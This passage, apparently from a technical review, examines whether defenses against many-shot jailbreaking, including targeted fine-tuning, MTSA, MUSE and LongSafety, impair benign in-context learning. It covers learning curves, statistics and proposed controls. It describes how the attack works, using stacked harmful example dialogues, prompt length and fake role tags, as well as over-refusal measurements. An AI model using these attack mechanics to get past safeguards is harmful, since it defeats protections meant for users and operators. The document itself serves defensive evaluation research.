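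All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If every test question comes after the same 64 examples, one unlucky draw of examples affects them all. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the sharing tripled the standard error. Drawing new examples for each question, as in step 2, avoids most of this problem.

### Testing the test

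An evaluator can also test whether the procedure would catch a loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how fine-tuning changes a model's safety behavior and borrows two checks from laboratory practice. The first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The second creates changes of known strength by fine-tuning on medical advice with a chosen share of harmful answers, then finds how small a change the method can detect.

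Two checks are easy to add. The evaluator can run the undefended model twice to see whether the analysis reports a loss where there is none. The evaluator can also secretly give the undefended model 32 shots where the test calls for 64, or scramble the labels on a quarter of its examples. If the analysis misses this planted loss, its failure to find one in the defended model means little.

Kaplan also found that step-by-step reasoning could hide a change. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Nobody has shown that this happens with in-context learning, but it easily could, because a model that reasons may work out a rule from a few examples that it would otherwise need many to learn.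 If users can switch reasoning off, the evaluator should test both settings.

### Separating examples from length

More shots also mean a longer prompt. If a defended model does badly at 64 shots, it may have stopped learning from examples, or it may just handle long prompts worse.

In attack experiments by Kim and colleagues, prompt length mattered more than content. They used harmful examples of three sizes, so that a full window of 128,000 tokens held 128, 512 or 2,048 of them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt rather than the number of examples, and it rose sharply as the window neared full. A researcher who had varied only the number of examples would have mistaken the effect of length for an effect of number.

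The control, which Yan and colleagues used on rule-finding tasks, keeps the length fixed and changes only the number of different examples. In the invented example, the evaluator would pad the four-shot prompt to the length of the 64-shot prompt. Suppose the undefended model then drops from 61% to 60% and the defended one from 58% to 57%. The added length has lowered each score by only one point, so it can't explain the 15-point loss at 64 shots. If the defended model had dropped to 45% instead, length would be the likely cause. Repeated copies of the four examples make better padding than ordinary prose because they keep the dialogue format that the defense may be reacting to.

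A benign prompt with the same number of shots as the attack may still differ from it in length. For example, 64 attack examples of 170 tokens each take up about 11,000 tokens, while 64 short customer messages might take up 2,000. If the defense adds text, the undefended model should get the same amount of neutral text in the same place.

### Comparing defenses at equal attack success

A weak defense will often seem to reduce benign performance only slightly because it does very little. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that a set of sample refusals lowered the GSM8K score by 0.9 points, while the safety-training method MUSE lowered it by 2.3. But the sample refusals only cut the success rate of a 32-shot attack from 63.5% to 55.0%, while MUSE cut it to 25.0%. These results don't show which defense loses less performance for the same protection. A weaker version of MUSE that also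 left the attack success rate at 55.0% might have lowered the GSM8K score by less than 0.9 points.

The comparison is easy when one defense does better on both measures. SafeEnd cut the attack success rate to 4.2% and lost 0.3 points, so it beat both of the others on both measures, at least on GSM8K. When one defense stops more attacks but another loses less performance, the evaluator has to adjust them until they stop the attack equally well before comparing their learning curves. Most defenses have a setting that can be adjusted, such as the amount of fine-tuning, the threshold of a filter, the number of sample refusals or the strength of a steering vector. It is better still to run each defense at several settings and plot the performance loss against the attack success rate, since one defense may lose less at a 20% success rate and another at 5%.

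Researchers who work on speeding up models already do something similar. Song and colleagues compared methods that save time by skipping parts of the attention calculation. At a nominal budget of 5%, their method scored 19.8 points higher than another method, XAttn, but it used 5.34% of the calculation while XAttn used only 3.81%. When they retuned XAttn to use about the same share, the lead fell to 13.5 points, so almost a third of the original lead had come from the larger budget.

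Stripping role tags from user text can't be tuned, since the tags are either removed or left in. The evaluator can instead measure how often the attack still succeeds with the tags removed and tune the other defenses to match that rate.

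## Checking targeted fine-tuning with learning curves

The paper that introduced many-shot jailbreaking also contains the first measurement of how a defense affects learning from benign examples. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to resist the attack and plotted how the NLL of both harmful and benign answers changed with the number of shots. As training went on, the benign curves went flat, so benign examples had stopped helping. This could mean that the defense damaged in-context learning or that the model had nothing left to learn from the examples, and the experiment doesn't show which.

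### The training set and the tests

Anil and colleagues wanted the model to give a benign answer whatever came before it, without losing its ability to handle long prompts. In the training prompts, they varied whether the example questions, the example answers, and the target question (the one the model has to answer) were benign or harmful. The target answer was benign in all eight combinations. Each prompt contained 1 to 10 examples.

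One of the eight is the standard attack, with harmful questions and answers followed by a final harmful question, but the model is trained to answer that last question safely. Another contains only benign questions and answers. The benign question-answer pairs came from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and the safe answers to harmful questions came from a similar dataset about harmlessness. A model without harmlessness training wrote the harmful answers.

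They then measured NLL on four kinds of prompt with 1 to 30 shots, up to three times as many as in training.

| Example questions | Example answers | Target question | Answer scored | Answer rewarded in training for this kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Harmful | Benign | Harmful | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | Harmful | Benign | Harmful | Benign |
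| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Benign |

In the first two rows, the model is tested on the same kind of answer it was trained to give. So apart from the longer prompts, the experiment doesn't include any benign task that was left out of training.

### What supervised training did

The supervised training used about 1.07 billion tokens. For harmful answers, it raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. The model started out less likely to give a harmful answer, but each further example still made one more likely. Anil and colleagues concluded that this kind of training doesn't protect against arbitrarily long attacks.

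The slope converged to zero for benign answers, both ordinary answers to ordinary questions and safe answers to harmful ones. After enough training, 30 good examples made a good answer no more probable than one example did. The paper plots the curves but doesn't give fitted slopes, so it's hard to know how close to zero the slopes came.

### Had the model learned the answers, or stopped using examples?

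Anil and colleagues think the model had already learned the distribution of benign answers, so the examples added nothing. This is plausible because, as on TriviaQA, earlier answers can show little more than the form of the next one, such as its length, tone and layout. The model would learn the same things from a billion tokens of training on similar answers.

Alternatively, training may have made the model less responsive to examples. The training set also gives some reason to expect this, since half of its combinations contain harmful example answers followed by a benign target answer. The model therefore does better in training if it ignores the assistant's earlier answers in the prompt.

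The harmful curves are the best evidence against a general loss of responsiveness to examples. After the same training, the model still became more likely to give harmful answers as the number of harmful examples grew. If it had stopped using examples altogether, these curves would also have been flat. But this doesn't rule out a narrower loss, in which the model still picks up a striking pattern like compliance with harmful requests but learns less from ordinary examples.

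The height of the flat line gives a little evidence about whether the model got worse. If the line had settled above the NLL that the original model reached with 30 examples, the model would clearly have lost some ability. Anil and colleagues mention a rise in the benign intercept only for reinforcement learning, which they contrast with supervised training. So the supervised model probably didn't get worse at these answers, but this doesn't show whether it could learn something new from a prompt.

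### Why a trained task can't settle it

A formula from Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, makes the problem precise. They treat the model as if it were weighing up which task it faces and updating its guess after each example. With two candidate tasks, the expected probability of the right answer after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ a^(rn+1) + (1 − ρ) b^(rn+1)] / [ρ a^(rn) + (1 − ρ) b^(rn)]

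Here ρ is the probability the model gives to the correct task before it sees any examples, a is the probability of the right answer under that task, and b is its probability under the other task. The remaining term, r, sets how much the model updates on each example. (Arora and colleagues call it K, which already stands for the floor of the power law here.)

If training pushes ρ to 1, the formula reduces to p(n) = a. Both n and r drop out, so the curve is flat however responsive the model is. On a new task, where ρ is still low, r makes a large difference. The following invented numbers use a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, with ρ at 0.999 for the trained task and 0.1 for the new one:

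| Task | Model | 0 examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Uses examples (r = 1) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Trained | Ignores examples (r = 0) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New | Uses examples (r = 1) | 26% | 38% | 78% |
| New | Ignores examples (r = 0) | 26% | 26% | 26% |

The benign tests that Anil and colleagues ran correspond to the top two rows.

Separating the explanations requires a task whose answers can't already be in the weights. The numbered-label classification described earlier would work well, especially if the evaluator randomly reassigns the numbers for every prompt. "My card hasn't arrived" might be category 31 in one prompt and category 8 in the next, so training can't supply the answer. With the examples written as dialogue turns, the evaluator could compare the learning curves from before and after fine-tuning. If the model had only learned the benign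 answers, both versions should improve at about the same rate. If it had become less responsive to examples, the fine-tuned version's curve should be flatter.

A higher starting NLL on the new task wouldn't by itself show that the model had become less responsive. After training on a billion tokens of ordinary assistant answers, the model may be less likely to reply with a bare number. That lowers ρ, and a few more examples may be needed to offset it, but the curve should then fall as before.

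### Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning

Other experiments show that both explanations are realistic, although none of them repeats the training that Anil and colleagues did.

Arora and colleagues trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on one of those sources. Modest amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the initial probability the models gave each source, but not how they modeled the text from each source. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that alignment training made harmful behavior less likely at the start of the prompt but no harder to learn from examples in it. This matches the harmful curves above and suggests that fine-tuning can change how likely a behavior is at the start while leaving the model's ability to learn from a prompt intact. However, the formula is only one way to describe the data,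 and a logistic curve fitted the fine-tuned small models slightly better.

There is also evidence that fine-tuning can reduce what a model gets from examples. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) studied a simplified attention model learning a linear rule. Lee, Sohn and Lee trained it to do one version of the task without examples, adjusting all its attention parameters. It then did worse when given examples, even on the task it had been trained on. In their solution, the prediction becomes an average over every input in the prompt, so with n examples the actual question gets a weight of only 1/(n + 1).

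Anil and colleagues' model, however, had benign curves that went flat instead of getting worse with more examples, and it had also trained on prompts that contained examples. The closer comparison is another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained on prompts with and without examples and updated only the value matrix, the part of the attention mechanism that determines what information gets passed along. Including examples in training improved learning from examples on the trained task but made it worse on other tasks.

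The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After this kind of training on humanities questions, accuracy with seven examples in the prompt rose on humanities but fell on science and mathematics. Seven is far fewer than a many-shot attack uses, but the result shows that testing only the trained task can miss losses elsewhere.

The choice of examples during training also seems to matter. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested each of four models on eight test sets, covering translation, database queries and turning sentences into formal representations. Models trained with randomly chosen examples in their prompts later gained little from closely related examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues shuffled the examples in their attack prompts. If they built the training prompts the same way, training would have done little to teach the model to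 use examples that resembled the target question.

A model can also learn information in its weights and become worse at using that information from the prompt. In *New News* (2025), as models fine-tuned on invented news stories got better at answering questions about a story from memory, they sometimes got worse at answering them with the story in the prompt. So even if Anil and colleagues are right that their model had learned the benign answers, it could also have become somewhat less responsive to the prompt.

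### Reinforcement learning

Anil and colleagues also tried targeted reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. They took general conversation data and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. When an attack worked, the preference model penalized the harmful answer. They started from a version of a smaller Claude model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The plots cover 200 training steps.

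The harmful curves behaved as they had under supervised training, with a higher intercept and about the same slope. The benign curves differed because the NLL of benign answers rose, so the model appeared to have become worse at giving good answers.

Anil and colleagues suggest that this comes from distribution shift. The test measures the NLL of a fixed set of written answers, and reinforcement learning may have changed how the model writes. Suppose the stored answer to a cooking question is a short paragraph, and the model now prefers a numbered list. The paragraph becomes less probable and its NLL rises, even if the list is just as good. Most of the training data was general conversation rather than many-shot prompts, so the model's style had ample opportunity to change. An evaluator could check this explanation by having people or another model grade the model's own answers.

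But distribution shift doesn't fit easily with the rest of the result. In the caption to their main figure, Anil and colleagues write that the benign slope also converged to zero under reinforcement learning, and they again attribute this to the model having learned the distribution of benign answers. If the model's style had moved away from the stored answers, examples of those answers should have helped it predict the next one. For instance, thirty short paragraphs in a row should make another short paragraph more likely. A curve that is both higher and flat is therefore better evidence of lost responsiveness than the supervised curve is. It's still weak evidence, since the paper gives no fitted slope here either, and much of the rise may come from choices of wording that the model can't predict from examples of other answers.

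### The temperature check

Anil and colleagues considered another reason for the higher NLL. Reinforcement learning can make a model put more probability on the words it already ranks as most likely, as lowering the temperature does. Answers the model would be unlikely to generate then become even less probable. If that were the whole explanation, scoring the answers at a higher temperature should bring the NLL back down.

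They tried six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best, 1.3, lowered the NLL by much less than it had risen during reinforcement learning, so they ruled out temperature as the main cause.

However, they ran this check on insulting answers from Claude 2.0 and compared the result with the rise in NLL during general reinforcement learning, without the many-shot attacks. The 2024 preprint makes the remark about temperature when discussing that general training. The remark doesn't apply to the benign curves, because nobody rescored the benign answers or used the model that had been through targeted training. Readers of the conference version could easily think it does, since it appears there in the caption of the figure with those curves. A single temperature setting also can't undo a change that affects some words more than others, such as a new habit of opening with a polite phrase.

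### The missing measurements

An obvious next test would have been to use the six question-answering datasets with which Anil and colleagues showed that ordinary in-context learning follows a power law. Targeted training didn't use them as its benign data, and the code for measuring their curves already existed. But the paper reports those curves only for the base model behind Claude 2.0, and there appears to be no second measurement after targeted training. Some of the datasets are weak tests, as TriviaQA shows, but a flat curve on several of them would have been much harder to explain as the model having already learned the answers.

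A separate part of the same team replicated the attack on HarmBench with its own code, but that work didn't cover targeted training.

The closest follow-up is by Ackerman and Panickssery, whose fine-tuning did flatten the harmful slope. They checked in-context learning with the parity task and did not repeat the benign NLL curves. Each of their roughly 4,000 examples had to fit in a window of 8,192 tokens, so they trained on at most about 33 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used. Even repeating the benign NLL measurements exactly on their model might produce different curves, because with so much less training it had less chance to memorize the benign answers.

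## Checking fine-tuning with held-out tasks

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned a model to resist many-shot jailbreaks, then tested whether it could still learn a task that was not in its training data. Anil and colleagues had not run such a test. On the parity task, where the model has to pick up a running count from examples, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original. This is the best published evidence that targeted fine-tuning can leave benign in-context learning intact, but it comes from a single task, which resembles some of the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery also found that AI judges preferred the original model's replies in long harmless conversations.

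### The training

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They made one pass over about 4,000 examples, because using more hadn't helped further in pilot runs. They updated every layer, which is somewhat worrying because when Lee and colleagues adjusted all the attention parameters in their simplified model, it lost in-context learning. But the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was only 10⁻⁶, so the model probably didn't change much.

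More than half of the training examples were attacks, about 2,400 prompts in total. For every shot count from 8 to 49, the researchers built 24 prompts in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and for every count from 8 to 65, they built 24 in which it insults the user. Each prompt ends with a recovery, in which the assistant refuses the last harmful request or answers without an insult. The researchers trained the model only on that final reply. Half of the prompts use Llama's real role tags, and the rest use made-up tags, as an attacker would if the company running the model stripped the real ones.

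Most of the rest of the set consisted of harmless conversations of up to 40 exchanges, drawn from one public dataset about science and another about everyday matters. The others were a few number-sequence tasks.

### The protection

The table shows the share of replies that judges rated appropriate under the longest attack that reliably fit, which was 28 shots for Harmful3 and 48 for the others. These attacks used the real role tags. The ranges cover the ratings from two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo.

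| Attack | Same source as the training data? | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Yes | 3–4% | 97–100% |
| Harmful1 | Yes | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful2 | No | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful3 | No | 78–79% | 96% |

The protection also held on two sets of harmful questions the model had not trained on. The slope became much flatter and often disappeared, whereas Anil and colleagues had found that fine-tuning left it about the same.

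Ackerman and Panickssery think the made-up tags explain the difference. They write that without the tags, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The range of shots may matter too, since a slope that stays flat within the range used for training could get steeper beyond it. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful answers and 65 of insults, and tested on up to 48.

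They also tried training the model to predict some of the fake assistant's replies inside the attack, hoping it would learn to tell the fake assistant from itself. This flattened the slopes very well, and they say the checks on other abilities looked good. They dropped this variant because the model might have been learning to misbehave. Learning curves for it would have been interesting, since a model that can distinguish whose behavior the examples show has less need to ignore them.

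### The context window

Ackerman and Panickssery stop their tests at 48 shots because, they write, the model's context window is 8,192 tokens. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) gives it as 128K, sixteen times as long. Meta's developer page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the release as an increase from 8K to 128K, so the paper's figure seems to be for the previous generation, Llama 3.

This changes what one of their estimates means. From the replies they had, they judged that Harmful1 attacks start to work when the NLL of the harmful answer falls to around 1.0. They extended the fine-tuned model's line and expected it to reach that level at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is a quarter of the model's context window, so by their own estimate an attacker has room to get past the defense. They describe it as about four times the window, which would put it out of an attacker's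 reach.

They list the short window as a limitation and say the slope might change with more shots. They argue that Anil and colleagues saw no such change up to hundreds of shots on larger models, and that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it appeared. The first argument is weak because most of those long curves came from models without this kind of fine-tuning. The second is reasonable, but longer attack prompts would also train the model to ignore longer runs of examples, so the benign tests would need repeating.

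### The parity result

Ackerman and Panickssery describe the two models' parity results as "essentially identical". They plot the two curves but don't give the scores in the text, say how many test strings they used, or report a statistical test of the difference.

The number of test strings matters. Suppose there were 100 at each shot count, as in the attack tests, and both models got 80% right. Treating the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

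√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points.

Even with identical scores, a non-inferiority test could then rule out only losses bigger than about 9 points. Two curves that agree at many shot counts are better evidence than one pair of scores, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, though a reader can't calculate it.

The prompts were also short. The parity prompts had at most 64 examples, which probably take up around 3,000 tokens. That is less than half of the context window the paper assumed and a small fraction of the real one. These tests would have missed a loss that appears only in long prompts.

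Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the fine-tuned model can still use in-context learning to master novel tasks. Their experiment supports this for one novel task on one small model.

### Could the sequence tasks have hidden a loss?

A bigger problem is that the parity task resembles the number-sequence tasks in the training data. Suppose training on attacks lowers the model's score by 10 points on any task it has to learn from examples, and training on number sequences raises its score by 10 points on tasks about digits. The parity score would stay the same, but the model would score 10 points lower when a company uses examples to teach it to sort customer complaints.

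Training on a few sequence tasks could improve parity, even though parity follows a different rule, because in-context training can transfer to very different tasks. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on classification examples with arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels, so the models had to learn the labels from the prompt. The training data was all natural language, but the models also got better at list functions, where a model has to infer an operation on lists of numbers, and a 62-billion-parameter model with symbol tuning beat a 540-billion-parameter model without it.

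Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that transfer is not always that broad, since adding examples to the training prompts improved performance on the trained task but worsened it on others. If transfer were always broad, the sequence tasks would have protected in-context learning in general, and the parity result would be as good as it looks. With only a few sequence tasks of one type, it is safer to assume that transfer is narrow.

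The model could also satisfy both parts of its training without preserving in-context learning in general. Half of the attack prompts trained it to disregard a dialogue pasted into the user's message, while the sequence tasks trained it to use a list of digits pasted into the same place. A model that treated dialogues and digits differently would do well on both kinds of training prompt and on parity, but it would still learn less from two hundred labeled complaints written as questions and answers.

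An ablation, a repeat of the training with one ingredient removed, would have helped settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. It would mean training a second model without the sequence tasks, then testing the original and both fine-tuned versions on parity and on numbered-label classification in dialogue form. If performance on parity fell only in the version trained without sequence tasks, those tasks had preserved it. If both fine-tuned versions did worse than the original at classification, the sequence tasks had not prevented that decline. The ablation would have needed little compute, since one training run takes only about 4,000 examples.

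### Over-refusal and short conversations

Fine-tuning did not make the model too cautious. On OR-Bench, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the original. It also refused slightly more of the toxic requests, but that difference wasn't significant. When harmful requests came with no examples before them, judges rated 96–100% of the fine-tuned model's replies appropriate, compared with 92–99% of the original's.

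On MT-Bench, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.33, which would be a gain, to 0.57. Ackerman and Panickssery report this as no significant difference, which is correct. But with a standard error of about 0.23, the smallest margin that a non-inferiority test would support is

0.12 + 1.645 × 0.23 ≈ 0.50.

Half a point is not negligible on this benchmark. It is how much Chen and colleagues found that MUSE, one of the safety-training methods they tested, took off the same model's score, and they treat MUSE's losses as a real cost. (Their original model scored only 7.1, so comparisons between the papers are rough.)

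The fine-tuned model gained 0.09 on the first turn and lost 0.33 on the second. Neither change was significant, and the two differ by only about one standard error. The difference is still worth noting because the clearest loss in the paper occurred in long conversations.

### Long harmless conversations

Ackerman and Panickssery also had both models reply at the end of long harmless conversations. They showed the judges the two replies to each message, in both orders, and asked which was more appropriate.

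| Test set | What comes before the last message | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: prefers fine-tuned / original | GPT-4 Turbo: prefers fine-tuned / original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless1 | Harmful requests, each refused | 48% / 36% | 52% / 29% |
| Harmless2 | Harmful requests, each refused | 67% / 15% | 70% / 11% |
| Nice | Unrelated ordinary questions, each answered normally | 23% / 52% | 20% / 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Earlier turns of the same conversation | 22% / 53% | 18% / 53% |

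The percentages don't add up to 100, presumably because a judge's choice sometimes changed with the order. All the differences are significant except Claude's on Harmless1.

The judges preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals to the original model's. For example, when a user requested instructions for making fake IDs, the original model declined and offered other help, while the fine-tuned model explained that making them could have serious legal consequences. For ordinary replies, the judges preferred the original model by more than two to one.

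The Nice result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Its prompts are long runs of unrelated questions with harmless answers, in the same format as a many-shot jailbreak. This makes them more similar than the parity prompts to the benign prompts that a defense might damage. However, the judges rated whether the final reply was appropriate, which doesn't show how much the model learned from the earlier answers.

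Ackerman and Panickssery find reassurance in a second test, in which the judges rated each reply separately as appropriate or not. On Nice, the fine-tuned and original models scored within a point of each other. On Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned model scored 88% and the original 93% with Claude as judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, they scored 69% and 78%, and neither Chatbot Arena difference was significant.

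This is much less reassuring than it sounds. The instructions for single replies included the line "I'm not interested in whether the response is thorough or clever" and limited the judge to whether the reply went against normal safety training, so a harmless but unhelpful reply should pass. The instructions for pairs had no such restriction, so only the paired test could detect a loss of quality, and the two tests can disagree without either being wrong.

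Even as a safety check, the single ratings are noisy. GPT-4 Turbo's 9-point difference has a 95% interval from a 3-point gain to a 21-point loss. That interval treats the two models' replies as separate samples, but both models answered the same 100 messages, so a paired analysis might have been more sensitive. For example, if the judge's verdict had worsened on 12 messages and improved on 3, the same 9-point difference would have been statistically significant, because the chance of a split at least that bad is about 2% when there is no real loss.

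It's also unclear why GPT-4 Turbo labeled 31% of the fine-tuned model's Arena replies inappropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery say that neither model ever produced a truly inappropriate reply. If they are right, many of those labels are wrong, and a test with that many errors could easily miss a real change.

### Is the difference only style?

Ackerman and Panickssery read some of the replies and concluded that the fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style and tendency to use lists that models learn from reinforcement learning from human feedback. They include three pairs of replies in which the judges preferred the original model's reply.

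Style is clearly part of the difference, but some content is missing too. The original model uses a numbered list to answer a question about preventing diabetes, while the fine-tuned model uses a short paragraph. The original recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, but the fine-tuned model suggests only "regular physical activity". In another pair, where neither reply contains a list, a user says that a front door key has become stiff and asks if it will get worse. The original takes 82 words and suggests lubricating the key, replacing it or checking the lock. The fine-tuned model takes 52 words to say that it may get worse and the lock could jam or break. This answers the question more directly but offers no way to fix the key. The three pairs were hand-picked, so they can't show how common this loss of content is.

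Research on other kinds of fine-tuning gives the style explanation some support. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that fine-tuning pushes a chat model back toward its behavior before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it fell after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Scores on a test of instruction following fell by roughly 8 to 15 points, while skills that post-training had barely improved hardly changed. The tendency to write lists comes from post-training, but models can already learn from examples before that stage, which could explain why the style changed while performance on parity held up.

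But a change in length can be a warning sign. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned chat models on new facts and found that their answers shrank to half their former length or less. Scores on instruction following, reasoning and coding fell by 35 points on average, and replies failed more often the further their length drifted from the original model's. This training had a different purpose and did far more damage than Ackerman and Panickssery report, so the result doesn't show that the shorter replies here were worse, only that a change described as "style" isn't necessarily harmless.

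One useful test is to have another model rewrite both replies in the same layout, without adding or removing information, and then ask the judges again. If the preference disappears, layout caused it, but if it remains, the replies differ in content.

The other test matters more for in-context learning. It gives both models the same final question after 0, 4, 16 and 48 harmless exchanges. If the fine-tuned model's replies are just as short with no earlier exchanges as with many, training has changed its default style, and the earlier exchanges have little effect on length. If the two models reply similarly at first but differ more as exchanges are added, training has changed how the model uses earlier context. The lower second-turn score on MT-Bench is weak evidence for this second explanation.

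The most likely cause of a change in default style is the harmless part of the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model to reproduce assistant replies it hadn't written, including some from a dataset made for fine-tuning small models. They suspect that more numerous and varied harmless examples would fix the problem. Shi and colleagues suggest a more specific remedy. They had the original model answer a set of general instructions, then kept the fine-tuned model close to those answers during training. This reduced the average decline on five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. Based on their comparisons, they attribute the improvement to using the model's own answers. The same approach would be easy to try with Llama and many-shot attacks and might preserve the model's conversational style, but in-context learning would still need a separate test.

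### Replications and follow-ups

Ackerman and Panickssery recommend further testing before a frontier lab uses their method in a product, and say the change of style in long conversations needs attention. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the parity result or a test of the same training on a larger model. Chen and colleagues compared defenses on the same Llama model in May 2026, but they chose MTSA and MUSE as their two training methods.

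## Checking safety training on multi-turn and long conversations

MTSA and MUSE train models to resist multi-turn attacks, and LongSafety trains them to resist harmful requests in long prompts. None of these methods targets only many-shot jailbreaks, but MTSA and MUSE cut the success rate of these jailbreaks by more than half in tests by Chen and colleagues.

The papers that introduced the methods report little or no loss of ability, but Chen and colleagues found that MTSA and MUSE lowered every ability score they measured. All of these results come from general benchmarks, so they don't show whether the models still learn from examples in the prompt. The closest evidence is that ordinary instruction tuning has sometimes reduced this kind of learning much more than other abilities.

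### How the methods work

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) train an attacker model and a defended model against each other. The attacker talks to the defended model for up to five turns. It writes out its reasoning before each message and uses tricks such as role play or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Guo and colleagues then update both models. They run this cycle three times, each time with 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

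The defended model learns from how conversations end. At a given turn it writes two replies, r and r′, and the conversation continues separately from each. A reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness, giving R and R′. Training then minimizes

((1/η) [Δ(r) − Δ(r′)] − (R − R′))²

where Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability and η sets how strongly the model reacts to rewards. With η = 1 and a reward gap of 0.5, the better reply should become about 1.65 times as likely relative to the other. This way the model can learn to avoid an early reply that looks harmless but leads to a jailbreak later.

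*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds attacks with a tree search. Each branch is a possible next message, and the search favors branches that have led to harmful answers. *MUSE* pairs each harmful answer with a safer one that the model writes on reflection. It does the same for an earlier turn if enough of the simulated conversations passing through that turn ended in a jailbreak. It then trains the model on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the safer answer more likely relative to the other.

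Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *LongSafety*, a training set of about 17,000 prompts that average 40,900 tokens, each paired with a safe response. In some prompts, the long text is harmless but the question is harmful or misleading. In others, part or all of the text is harmful. They modeled one task on many-shot jailbreaking, but only one of the eight tasks in the training set has text that is harmful throughout. They fine-tuned six models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

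### What the original papers found

The table shows scores before and after training. The attacks are the strongest ones from each method's own paper.

| Method | Model | Attack success rate | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Zephyr-7B | 74.5% → 23.5% | 6.76 → 6.78 | Not tested |
| MTSA | Llama-2-7B | 50.5% → 24.0% | 5.64 → 5.57 | Not tested |
| MUSE | Llama-3-8B | 36.0% → 1.5% | 7.14 → 6.71 | 78.14% → 78.44% |
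| MUSE | Llama-3-70B | 44.5% → 5.5% | 7.98 → 7.94 | 92.15% → 92.46% |
| MUSE | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% → 47.5% | 7.96 → 7.83 | 91.60% → 89.61% |

MTSA also lowered both models' AlpacaEval scores by about one point. Its effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. In the main results, the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest falls from 28.3% to 23.1% for Zephyr and from 34.0% to 25.2% for Llama, but according to the text, over-refusal rose by 5.62%.

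Yan, Zeng and colleagues report no statistically significant decline after MUSE. Scores on MMLU and GPQA stayed within a point of the originals, but Qwen lost 2.0 points on GSM8K. With 1,319 questions, the standard error of that loss is about 1.1 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples, so a non-inferiority test could only rule out losses above 3.9 points. MT-Bench scores fell for all three models. Llama-3-8B's score fell by 0.43, compared with 0.18 after ordinary DPO.

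Huang and colleagues write that their training caused no decline on other tasks. Average scores did rise for all six models, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.42% to 28.83% on LongBench v2, a difference of eight questions out of 503. That drop is well within the noise, and the other five models improved on the benchmark.

The older LongBench is more relevant, because it includes some tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's score on it rose from 39.9 to 44.6, but Huang and colleagues report only the total, which also covers summarization and questions about documents. The rise may also have little to do with safety training, since Llama improved at least as much when the researchers replaced LongSafety with short safety conversations and ordinary long-prompt data. Practice with long prompts could therefore have hidden a loss caused by the safety examples, as number-sequence tasks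 could have hidden one in the parity test.

### The comparison by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with MTSA and MUSE to compare these methods with their own defense, SafeEnd. The table shows how many points each model lost.

| Benchmark | Llama, undefended | Lost with MTSA | Lost with MUSE | Qwen, undefended | Lost with MTSA | Lost with MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
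| GSM8K | 78.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 89.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| GPQA | 29.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 42.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 22.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Loong | 28.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| LongBench v2 | 27.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

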